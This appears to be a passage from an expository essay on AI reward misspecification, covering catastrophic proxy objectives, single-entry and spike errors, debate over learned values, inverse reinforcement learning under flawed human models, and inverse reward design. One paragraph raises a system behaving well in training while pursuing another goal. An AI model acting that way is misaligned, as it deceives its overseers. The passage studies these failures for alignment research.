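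Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a solution in which people update the proxy as the system works. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes where a unit of resources makes the most and the least difference to true utility, and the system holds everything else constant. The system then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most and, given compactness, approaches the best state. Neth objects that this requires people to know how much every attribute matters in every state, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

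### Counting everything at the wrong rates

Leaving something out is only one way to get an objective wrong. Neth points out that a proxy may include every attribute but weigh them badly. People who know that happiness and beauty both matter, but have no idea how much, might just add them up. A proxy may also track something that people don't value at all but that usually goes along with something they do value. The proof about omitted attributes covers this last kind of proxy, since it doesn't require true utility to rise with the attributes the proxy counts, but it doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute.

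Cross and colleagues study the case of wrong weights. They first define an optimiser broadly, as anything that takes a starting probability distribution over states, an objective $g$ and a level of power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the expected score on $g$, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose scores are close to the maximum.

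An objective $g$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution $p$ and every optimiser $\Omega$,

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[u(x)] \le \eta$$

In words, enough optimisation always brings expected true value down to $\eta$ or lower in the limit. Here $\eta$ is a level of value, though Marklund and colleagues use the same letter for a degree of damage. If $\eta$ is the worst possible value, the objective is simply called catastrophic. The definition is strict. If a wonderful state and a terrible one share the top score, some optimisers would pick the wonderful one, so the objective doesn't count as catastrophic, even though optimising it would be reckless.

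For the case of wrong weights, Cross and colleagues assume that the system's score rises with every attribute that people care about. The system so ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, but it could end up anywhere on that frontier. They prove that an $\eta$-catastrophic objective of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to people. The largest possible loss is therefore the difference in value between the best and worst points on the frontier.

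Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as the budget allows and customers get no satisfaction. Some objective that increases with both attributes has its maximum there. This isn't the worst possible outcome, because a restaurant with no satisfaction and no meals would be worse. In general, the frontier can contain the worst state only if every reachable state that is lower than it on one attribute is higher on another. Cross and colleagues regard sets of reachable states with such a point as possible but not very natural.

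The theorem puts no limit on how wrong the weights are, so it doesn't show that *slightly* wrong weights are dangerous. Neth's example of happiness and beauty, with lower bounds of zero, is a convenient way to test whether they are. Suppose people value the two equally, but the objective gives happiness more weight.

| Weight on happiness (beauty = 1) | Beauty that remains | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
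| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 19 or more | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Doubling one weight loses less than 3% of the available value. A weight has to be wrong by a factor of nineteen to do as much harm as leaving beauty out. The design is fairly forgiving of misjudged trade-offs here, mainly because extra happiness eventually takes so many resources that even a biased system produces a lot of beauty.

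A system that acts over many steps may be far more sensitive to a misjudged reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example with an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means, and a terminal goal, worth a large reward $M$. Moving on to the terminal goal commits the system to a very long time in a common state. The misjudged reward mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a small value of its own, $M/20$.

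Suppose that $M$ is 100 and the cycle takes a thousand steps. A system that keeps going for the terminal goal earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal for ever earns 5 per step by the faulty scores, so the system stays there, even though it earns nothing by the true ones. The error is only a twentieth of the largest reward and affects one state, but the system loses everything of value. The general bound on a maximiser's loss, twice the largest error per step, doesn't help here because it permits a loss of 10 per step when there was only 0.1 to lose. The mistake also seems easy to make, as when a teacher gives marks for buying the textbook.

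### One wrong entry

The remaining results from Cross and colleagues concern errors that can fall anywhere, with no assumption about attributes. In their railway junction, the only error is the score for the crash:

| Trains that turn | Value to people | Score in the system's table |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

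One optimiser that fits their definition uses the same kind of formula that researchers use for random human slips:

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the expected value to people is 0.5. At $k = 10$ the probability of a crash is about 70%, and the expected value drops to 0.26. At $k = 50$ a crash is more than 99% likely. With the one wrong cell in the table corrected, the same optimiser at $k = 10$ would instead raise the expected value to 0.87.

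The theorem behind the example assumes a finite set of states $X$, scores between 0 and 1, and people who regard no state as perfect, so that every true value is below 1. Suppose that the makers of a system can guarantee that at most a share $\beta$ of its scores is wrong. A catastrophic objective can pass this test if and only if

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The proof changes the worst state's score to 1. This single error makes the worst state the unique favourite. If $\beta$ is any smaller, the test allows no errors, so only the true values pass.

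At the junction, $1/|X|$ is 25%, but ten two-way switches have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings, so the makers would have to guarantee a disagreement rate below 0.1%, which means a perfect table. How much a single error matters depends on how thoroughly the system searches. If the system tried fifty random settings and chose the best by its table, it would have only about a 5% chance of finding the faulty entry. If it tried all 1,024, it would certainly find the error.

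People who are easier to please get some protection. If they regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic objective has to mark down every one of those states as well as raise the worst one. Provided that people's values take at least three different levels, the threshold becomes

$$\beta \ge \frac{|X_{\text{perfect}}| + 1}{|X|}$$

If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, for example, it would take 101 errors, or almost 10% of the table, to guarantee a disaster. A single error could still create a tie between the crash and the perfect settings, and the outcome would then depend on how the system breaks ties. The protection also relies on the scale having a maximum, because if the clerk could type 1.1, one wrong entry would again be enough to guarantee a disaster.

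One might hope that the trouble comes from treating each state as a separate entry, unrelated to its neighbours. In the real world, similar states usually have similar values. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world whose states are the points of an $n$-dimensional cube, with a value that changes continuously from point to point and runs from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best. The makers test the objective at random points. It passes if the probability of an error larger than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$:

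$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - u(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

The result is even bleaker than in the finite case. However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic objective passes.

The construction starts with the true values and trims the highest and lowest by less than $\alpha$, so that no state scores 1. It then adds a thin spike to exactly 1 at the worst state. A matching dip to 0 elsewhere keeps the scores on the full scale. Outside the spike and the dip, every error is within the tolerance. If both are narrow enough, the chance of testing a point inside either one is below $\beta$. The worst state is now the unique maximum, so a strong enough optimiser will select it.

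This is consistent with the bound of $2e$ on a maximiser's loss from a single decision, because that bound requires every score to be within $e$ of the truth and this test allows exceptions.

The spike can also be fairly wide and still be easy to miss. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.4 around the centre takes up less than 0.03% of the volume. Someone who tested a thousand random points would have about a 77% chance of missing it. Testing the worst state itself doesn't help much, because the spike can be right beside it, where the true value is almost as low.

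### How likely is a catastrophic objective?

Cross and colleagues built these objectives by hand, and they acknowledge that their theorems don't show that training would find one. They concede that the spike is not a particularly natural shape, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. They still advise looking beyond maximisers to designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

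For human mistakes, the spike is probably the least realistic of these cases. A clerk who makes one slip among 1,024 settings is unlikely to make it in the one cell that matters, though a harmful slip is more likely in a yard where many settings cause crashes. People often leave things out because they take them for granted. An objective without boredom is also simpler than one with it, so if training favours simple objectives, it should make omissions more likely and elaborate spikes less likely. The omitted-attribute model therefore seems a better guide to what could go wrong, although it doesn't show how often people omit something vital.

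Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that modern methods would produce omissions of this kind. The usual illustrations involve someone who writes down a description of value and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compares this with describing a face by hand and forgetting to mention nostrils, which is no longer how anyone builds face software. A system trained on many examples also learns an imperfect version of a face, but she thinks it would look very facelike to her most of the time. Similarly, a system that learned about human flourishing from many scenarios would probably get much closer to it than one given a written definition. She adds that even a written definition might be pretty close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years, instead of one writer for an hour.

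John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, replied that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two descriptions that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and a small difference in that representation may be disastrous by human standards. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning is good at matching human concepts. Hand-written rules for recognising speech or images would be hopelessly fragile, he said, but learned ones work. He granted that image classifiers make strange errors, but blamed their narrow training data. He expected a system with richer data, including touch and interaction with objects, to learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

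Wentworth largely agreed about trees but not about values. He also argued that a system can predict the world well without dividing it up as people do, and that nobody knows how to check whether its concepts match ours. An engineer who has to keep the world's largest bridge standing wouldn't be satisfied to know that earlier bridges of the same design had stood. Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, not offering a guarantee, and that difference accounts for much of their disagreement. If Grace's argument is right, it lowers the probability of disaster but doesn't put a bound on the loss.

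Another commenter suggested finding the picture that a classifier scores as most catlike, which bears more directly on maximisers than testing whether the classifier recognises cats. If that picture looked like a cat, we would have some reason to expect a learned idea of utopia to look like a utopia. The commenter then quoted researchers who had tried something similar. When they optimised an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, they got noise and meaningless fine patterns, a kind of optical illusion for the network.

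I think this is the hardest reply for Grace to answer, because her standard of being very facelike *most of the time* is about typical cases, and a maximiser searches for the most extreme one.

A program can draw convincing faces by imitating the range of faces it has seen, which is a different task from searching for the picture with the highest score. The evidence from image networks is still only an analogy. Shah accepted that things could well go badly if someone froze a system's learned idea of human values and then made the system much more capable. But he expected the system to keep learning, so that its idea of what people want would improve along with its abilities.

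Grace's comparison also assumes that training leaves a system with roughly the goal it was trained on. One commenter objected that a system might learn to behave well in training for the sake of some other goal. Nothing would then keep that goal close to human values, so it could be completely wrong instead of slightly wrong.

Several commenters also doubted that people can supply correct examples of values as easily as they can of faces. Almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, so a system that learns faces has plenty of correct answers to copy. One commenter wondered what a system that had learned from human examples would conclude about contested questions in population ethics, and suspected that its designers would have to build in some assumption about which human behaviour to treat as irrational. Another thought the main problem was that people don't know what they value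 in the unfamiliar situations a powerful system could create, rather than that values are complex or fragile.

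## Inferring goals from flawed behaviour

Engineers can have a system infer people's goals from their behaviour instead of asking them to describe or label what they value. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets a reward function and learns behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. People act on many values they would never think to write down, so this method can capture some that a written description would miss. But people also act on bad habits and false beliefs, which the system has to distinguish from what they want.

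### From choices to preferences

Suppose a commuter can travel by train or by bus, and over 100 mornings she takes the train 73 times and the bus 27 times. A system can run the Boltzmann formula backwards, from how often she makes each choice to its utility. With two options, the formula implies

$$u(\text{train}) - u(\text{bus}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{train})}{P(\text{bus})}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. The bus rides are mistakes by the commuter's own standards, but they help the system estimate how strongly she prefers the train. If she had taken the train every morning, the system would have learned only that she prefers it.

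Most applications involve a series of decisions, for which the formula uses the long-run value of an action instead of its immediate utility. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$. Two other human models are also common. The optimality model assumes that a person always takes one of the best available actions. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that she maximises her reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. All three portray people as optimal apart from some noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that human data differ observably from data generated from these models.

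### Preferences or irrationality?

A system that doesn't know how the commuter's choices relate to her preferences has to learn that as well. Her record fits at least three explanations:

- She prefers the train by 1, and she usually picks what she prefers.
- She prefers the bus by 1, and she usually picks what she likes less.
- She doesn't care, and out of habit she takes the train on 73% of mornings.

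All three predict the same choices on every future morning, so watching her for longer will not separate them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that looks for the simplest combination of a reward function and a human model will always have some degenerate solutions open to it. In the example, the claim that she prefers the bus and chooses badly is about as simple as the claim that she prefers the train and chooses well, since it only reverses two signs. The habit explanation may be simpler than either because it has no preferences to describe. A true account of a real person would have to specify both her preferences and her biases, which is likely to take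 longer than describing her behaviour directly.

A designer therefore needs something besides the commuter's behaviour to work out what she prefers. He could assume that people usually choose what they prefer, or treat her complaints about the bus as evidence of regret. He could also measure her biases in a game where her goal is known, and assume that she has the same biases on the way to work. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the human model and the reward function in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. Each approach adds an assumption about people that the observed choices can't confirm. Some of these assumptions will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the human model distorts the inferred preferences.

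### A nearly right model can fail badly

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question with theorems and experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, the reward function has unknown parameters $\theta$. The system picks the parameter values under which its human model makes the observed actions most likely. It does this calculation correctly, but its human model $\tilde\pi$ differs from the person's true behaviour $\pi^*$.

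They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how much worse the model predicts a person's actions than a perfect model would. In a single situation it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the commuter prefers the train by 1 and chooses with $\beta = 1$, but the system assumes that $\beta$ is 1.4. For a preference of that strength, it would predict a train ride on 80% of mornings instead of 73%. The divergence is about 0.015. If the system gave zero probability to something she does, the divergence would be infinite.

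Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for actions that can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed human model, any finite set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward function, but whose reward the system estimates badly. The observed actions are the ones she is most likely to take. The stated bound is that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Half looks too high when the estimate is in the middle of the range, where only a quarter can be guaranteed, but with either fraction the error doesn't shrink with the tolerance.

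For example, a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. She likes low settings if an unknown number $\theta$ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The system observes her choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. In fact she likes low settings, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose each setting in a tiny range next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the model. With a width of a millionth of a billionth, the divergence is only about 0.00001.

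At that width, however, the chance that she will choose any setting in the range is less than one in a million, even though no single point is more likely than setting 1. If the system watched her make many more choices, nearly all of them would be typical of someone who likes low settings, and the estimate would improve. Hong and colleagues consider the theorem unlikely to matter in practice for similar reasons. It requires the person's bias to affect exactly the actions that the system happened to observe, and these may not be representative of what she usually does.

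### When better models give better estimates

The second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. The condition requires the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to have a single peak and to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. This means that once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate will not make her switch to vanilla.

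If the person's true behaviour and the system's model both meet this condition, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. The left side is the expected squared error over possible datasets, and the right side averages the divergence over the states $s$ that the person visits.

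With unlimited data, the bound follows from scoring each candidate $\theta$ by the average log-probability that the system's model gives to the person's actions. No candidate can score higher than a perfect model of her would. The true parameter, used with the wrong human model, scores lower than the perfect model by exactly the average divergence, so the best-scoring candidate can beat the true parameter by at most that amount. If the best-scoring candidate is a distance $x$ from the true parameter, strong log-concavity means that it beats the true parameter by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$. So $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$ can't exceed the divergence.

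The bound is on the squared error, so it isn't a Lipschitz bound on the error itself if we measure the mistake by the divergence. But when the mistake is small, the divergence grows with the square of the gap between true and predicted probabilities, so halving the gap roughly halves the limit on the error.

In the commuter's case, the system that wrongly assumes a $\beta$ of 1.4 infers a preference of 0.71 instead of 1, an error of 0.29. If it only considers preferences of up to 1 in either direction, $c$ is about 0.2 and the theorem limits the error to about 0.4. If it considers preferences of up to 3, $c$ falls to about 0.03 and the limit rises to about 1, which is as large as the true preference. The guarantee weakens because someone with a very strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so her choices reveal little about its exact strength.

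Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-cell grid with an unknown reward. Going up from the centre is the best move if the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees a person go up can't tell whether the reward is low or high, and a small error in the human model could change the estimate from one to the other.

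They also apply the theorem to two human errors. The first is a false belief about what actions lead to, such as the illusion of control, in which people underestimate the role of chance. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference between the probabilities that the person and the system's model assign to the results of an action. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the average divergence is at most

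$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

The second is short-sightedness, in which the person discounts the future by $\gamma^*$ while the system assumes $\tilde\gamma$. The average divergence is then at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;\big|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\big|$$

Both bounds shrink in proportion to the person's bias, which is encouraging, but they can be extremely loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in some of the paper's experiments, $\Delta_P$ is multiplied by 75,000. The bound would then allow a divergence of 750 for a false belief of just 0.01, whereas the commuter's divergence was 0.015. At realistic settings, the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments.

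### Gridworlds, a moon landing and ten people

The simplest experiments used three gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell. Each map had a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and lava that trapped the agent and earned it nothing. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The system was given everything except the value of the goal, which it had to infer from the behaviour of a simulated person.

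Some of these simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the distant goal when the waypoint was close and safe. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. Hong and colleagues made each bias gradually stronger. The error in the inferred value rose with the divergence, and small divergences never produced large errors. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. On one map, the same false belief caused a larger error than on the other two, and it also changed the person's behaviour more.

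The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. The pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

Finally, ten people played a simplified version of the game. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. A system that assumed these people were expert pilots would misjudge the pad's position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then changed the system's model of human behaviour in steps, from an expert pilot towards this program. The estimate of the pad's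 position improved as the model became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the estimate.

These results cover several kinds of bias, including one that came from real people. However, the system had to find only a single number and already knew the rest of the reward function, which made the tasks much easier. It did not have to discover an unexpected goal. The tests with human data also averaged ten players into one, which would hide individual habits.

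The theorem and the experiments show how far the inferred reward is from the true one, but not how much value people lose when a system acts on the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues explain that they could not bound this loss without knowing where the system would be used, because some environments amplify small differences between reward functions.

### Which errors a human model can absorb

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate assume unlimited data and work out exactly which errors in a human model still lead to an acceptable reward function. They use two standards for this. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to recommend the same best behaviour as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

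Suppose the commuter can also drive. Over 100 mornings she takes the train 60 times, the car 25 times and the bus 15 times, but she drives that often only out of habit and prefers the bus to the car. A system with the Boltzmann model correctly infers that she likes the train best but wrongly ranks the car second. This mistake does no harm while the trains are running, but if they stop, the system will favour the car over the bus.

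| Assumed human model | Same best behaviour if | Same ranking of all behaviours if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model is exactly right | never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the model is right except for $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | the model is right except for the weight on randomness |

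The optimality model assumes that people never make mistakes, so it would rate the commuter's three ways of travelling as equally good, since she uses all of them. The Boltzmann model handles mistakes much better, but only when people choose what is best for them more often than anything else. The woman who plays cliff-hanger clips night after night doesn't meet that condition. If systematic biases make a bad option people's most frequent choice, the system will infer that this option is best.

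None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. The test behind this result was strict, counting any change in the best behaviour as a failure. Skalse and Abate expected that if the assumed discount factor was nearly right, the inferred preferences would be similar to the true ones, but the following year they showed that this isn't guaranteed.

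*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between 0 and 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all behaviours in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs. The distance also sets an upper limit on the loss from optimising one reward function when the other is true, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

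They illustrate the reason with a choice between two routes, one direct and one through an intermediate stop. Suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step, and her reward function gives her 900 extra points for reaching the stop and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. To her, the two changes are worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't affect what she does. Losing 900 and then gaining 1,000 would also have no effect. The system therefore can't tell from her behaviour which of these reward functions she has.

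If the system assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it values the first pair of changes at 900 − 890 = 10 points, and the reverse at −10. When the other differences between the routes total only a few points, different routes are best under these two reward functions. The system has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't help, because if the error is a hundred times smaller, changes a hundred times larger produce the same 10 points.

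Wrong beliefs about the results of actions have a similar effect. Suppose someone walks on ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives 3 points for moving straight right and none for the diagonals. Another takes away 3 points for moving straight right and gives 3 for either diagonal. On the ice, a step to the right earns 1 point on average under both, so they can lead to the same behaviour. On dry ground, every step goes where she intends, so the first reward function rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it. A system that mistakes the ice for dry ground can't determine which one it should have inferred.

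A third result concerns small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour. If the commuter prefers the train by 0.01, she takes it on about 50.2% of mornings, compared with about 49.8% if she prefers the bus by 0.01, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate concede that this is not very worrying if it only happens to people who hardly care. However, their theorem also covers reward functions of a fixed, larger size. A reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out, as in the example of the two routes, and leave only a weak preference to affect behaviour.

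### Why the two groups disagree in tone

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of humans will make inferred rewards more accurate, while Skalse and Abate call their own results "a serious challenge" to inferring preferences from behaviour. The two groups' results on short-sightedness can both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they measure different things under different assumptions. One shows that the error in the inferred reward shrinks along with the error in the discount factor, and the other shows that it need not shrink at all.

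Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate about what counts as an error. When the system assumed a $\beta$ of 1.4 and inferred a preference of 0.71 instead of 1, Hong and colleagues would record an error of 0.29. Skalse and Abate would record none, because the system still ranks the train above the bus. If the system infers that a commuter prefers the bus by 0.01 when she prefers the train by 0.01, Hong and colleagues would record an error of only 0.02, while Skalse and Abate would record the largest error possible. Skalse and Abate's measure follows the loss more closely, but it gives a trivial preference the same weight as a vital one, even though the second mistake barely harms the commuter in absolute terms.

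The next difference is whether behaviour points to a single reward function. Hong and colleagues assume it does, and describe this as a separate issue from errors in the human model. In the two-route example, they are the same issue, because several reward functions fit the person's behaviour equally well and a slightly wrong discount factor turns this harmless ambiguity into a real disagreement about what to do. Skalse and Abate argue that most real problems have such ambiguity. The gridworld experiments could not have revealed it, because only the goal's value was in doubt.

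Hong and colleagues' positive result is an average over datasets and over the states a person visits. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, so a single bad pair breaks it. The two groups largely agree about the worst case, since the example with the dial is also a worst case. Skalse and Abate don't estimate how often people have reward functions with huge amounts that almost cancel. They suggest that designers might exclude such functions in advance, though this helps only if the true reward function isn't one of them. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

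Which result is more relevant depends on how much the designers already know. If they know the form of the reward function and need only a few numbers, such as the position of a landing pad, the optimistic result seems more relevant. If the system has to learn what people value from scratch, many reward functions will fit their behaviour, and the pessimistic result is more relevant. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of information, and using methods that allow for errors in the reward function.

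### The same slip can be harmless or disastrous

Knowing the size of an error in the human model is little help in predicting its harm unless we also know what kind of error it is. One important kind is an error about the choice set, the options that a person could choose from. In 2020 Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found that some of these errors do no harm on average, while others lead the system to infer the opposite of the truth.

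Suppose the commuter takes the train on 60 mornings, the bus on 22 and a taxi on 18. A system that doesn't know about taxis and ignores those mornings still infers that she prefers the train to the bus by ln(60/22), or about 1. In the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so leaving one option out doesn't change the inferred preferences among the rest.

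Suppose the system has only observed her during a rail strike, when she took the bus every day. If it assumes the trains were running, it will infer that she strongly prefers the bus. As in the taxi case, it has made one wrong assumption about one option, but here the inferred preference is the opposite of her real one. The same problem arises with the driver who wrongly believes the tunnel is closed, even if the system has correct data on which roads are open, when it is wrong about the options he thought he had.

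Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan reported in 2021, in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, that a system can learn more from an irrational person than from an optimal one if it knows the type of irrationality. For example, suppose the system knows that a woman counts anything she gets next week at half its value. If she turns down $100 today for a prize next week, the prize must be worth more than $200 to her. The same choice by a perfectly patient person would only show that the prize is worth more than $100.

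A bias can also make a choice less informative. If the impatient woman takes the $100 rather than wait for the prize, we learn only that the prize is worth less than $200 to her, whereas the same choice by a patient person would show that it is worth less than $100. A system that wrongly assumed she was patient would therefore put the value below $100, even if the prize was really worth $150 to her. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a better model reduces them. The same bias can thus provide information or cause errors, depending on whether the designers identified it correctly.

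### People who are still learning

All of these models assume that a person's habits stay the same while the system watches. But someone who has just moved to a city tries several ways of getting to work before she settles on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer from a person who makes mistakes at first and gradually improves. The system sees only her actions, not how much she enjoyed the results.

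They first assume only that her average daily loss, compared with always choosing the best option, approaches zero as she learns. Her total loss may keep growing. A system can then find good actions for her simply by predicting that whatever she did last time is best. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the system loses at most 1 point more in total than she does. For example, if she loses 20 points over her first 400 days, the system loses at most 21, or about 0.05 a day. When the right choice depends on the situation, the system copies what she last did in the same situation, and the extra loss is at most 1 point per situation.

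But the system may never learn the rest of her preferences. Someone who takes the train every day may love it and hate everything else, or she may like all the options equally. Her choices would look the same in either case, however long the system watched. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for learners of this general kind, no method can guarantee that its average error about the full reward function will shrink. They note that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice, since a designer may want a reward function that still works in a new environment.

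The prospects are better if the person makes Boltzmann-style random slips, based on an estimate of her own rewards that gradually becomes correct. The system can then count how often she has chosen each option and use the formula in reverse to infer her rewards, as with the commuter's 73 train rides. Her early mistakes remain in the count but make up a shrinking share of it. If her own total error grows with the square root of time, the system's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error still approaches zero. The bound is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the options, and the method requires the system to know $\beta$. It is still an open question whether similar guarantees hold for this kind of learner under the other measures of error.

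These results show that a system can outlast people's temporary mistakes by continuing to watch, but they offer much less protection against mistakes that people never correct. If the newcomer keeps taking the bus for years because she never finds out that the train is better, her average loss doesn't approach zero, and a system that copies her will keep recommending the bus.

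## Learning from mistaken instructions, reward functions and ratings

People also tell AI systems directly what they want, by writing reward functions, giving instructions or rating answers. A system can take this input literally or treat it as evidence of what the person meant, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as evidence of a goal.

### A reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot that she expects to meet only dirt paths and grass. The function rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and penalises it for driving on grass, which works well on a training map with those terrains. Alice never considers lava, so the function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the quickest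 way to the target.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose her function because it produced good behaviour on the map she had in mind, and nothing more. Let $w$ be the weights in the true reward function, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote, and $\tilde M$ her training map. Let $\tilde\phi$ list what the robot's route contains on average when it follows her function on that map, such as the number of grass squares. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ is then

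$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula, applied to a choice among reward functions instead of actions. Bayes' rule turns it around:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees her function, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every function she might have written. Without $Z(w)$, a reward function that gave every route a high value would look likely just because its numbers were large.

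No route on Alice's map crosses lava, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot has learned something about grass and targets, but lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 stay exactly as likely as they were before she wrote anything.

Suppose that on a new map the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour around the lava takes seven. Alice's function gives the direct route 6 and the detour 3. If the true weight on lava is −10, the direct route scores −4, and if it is 10, the direct route scores 16. Uncertainty alone doesn't keep a robot out of the lava if it thinks these two weights equally likely and maximises the average score, because the direct route still averages 6 and the detour 3.

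Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot samples reward functions that fit the evidence and scores each route by the lowest reward any of them gives it. The direct route now scores −4 and the detour 3, so the robot takes the detour.

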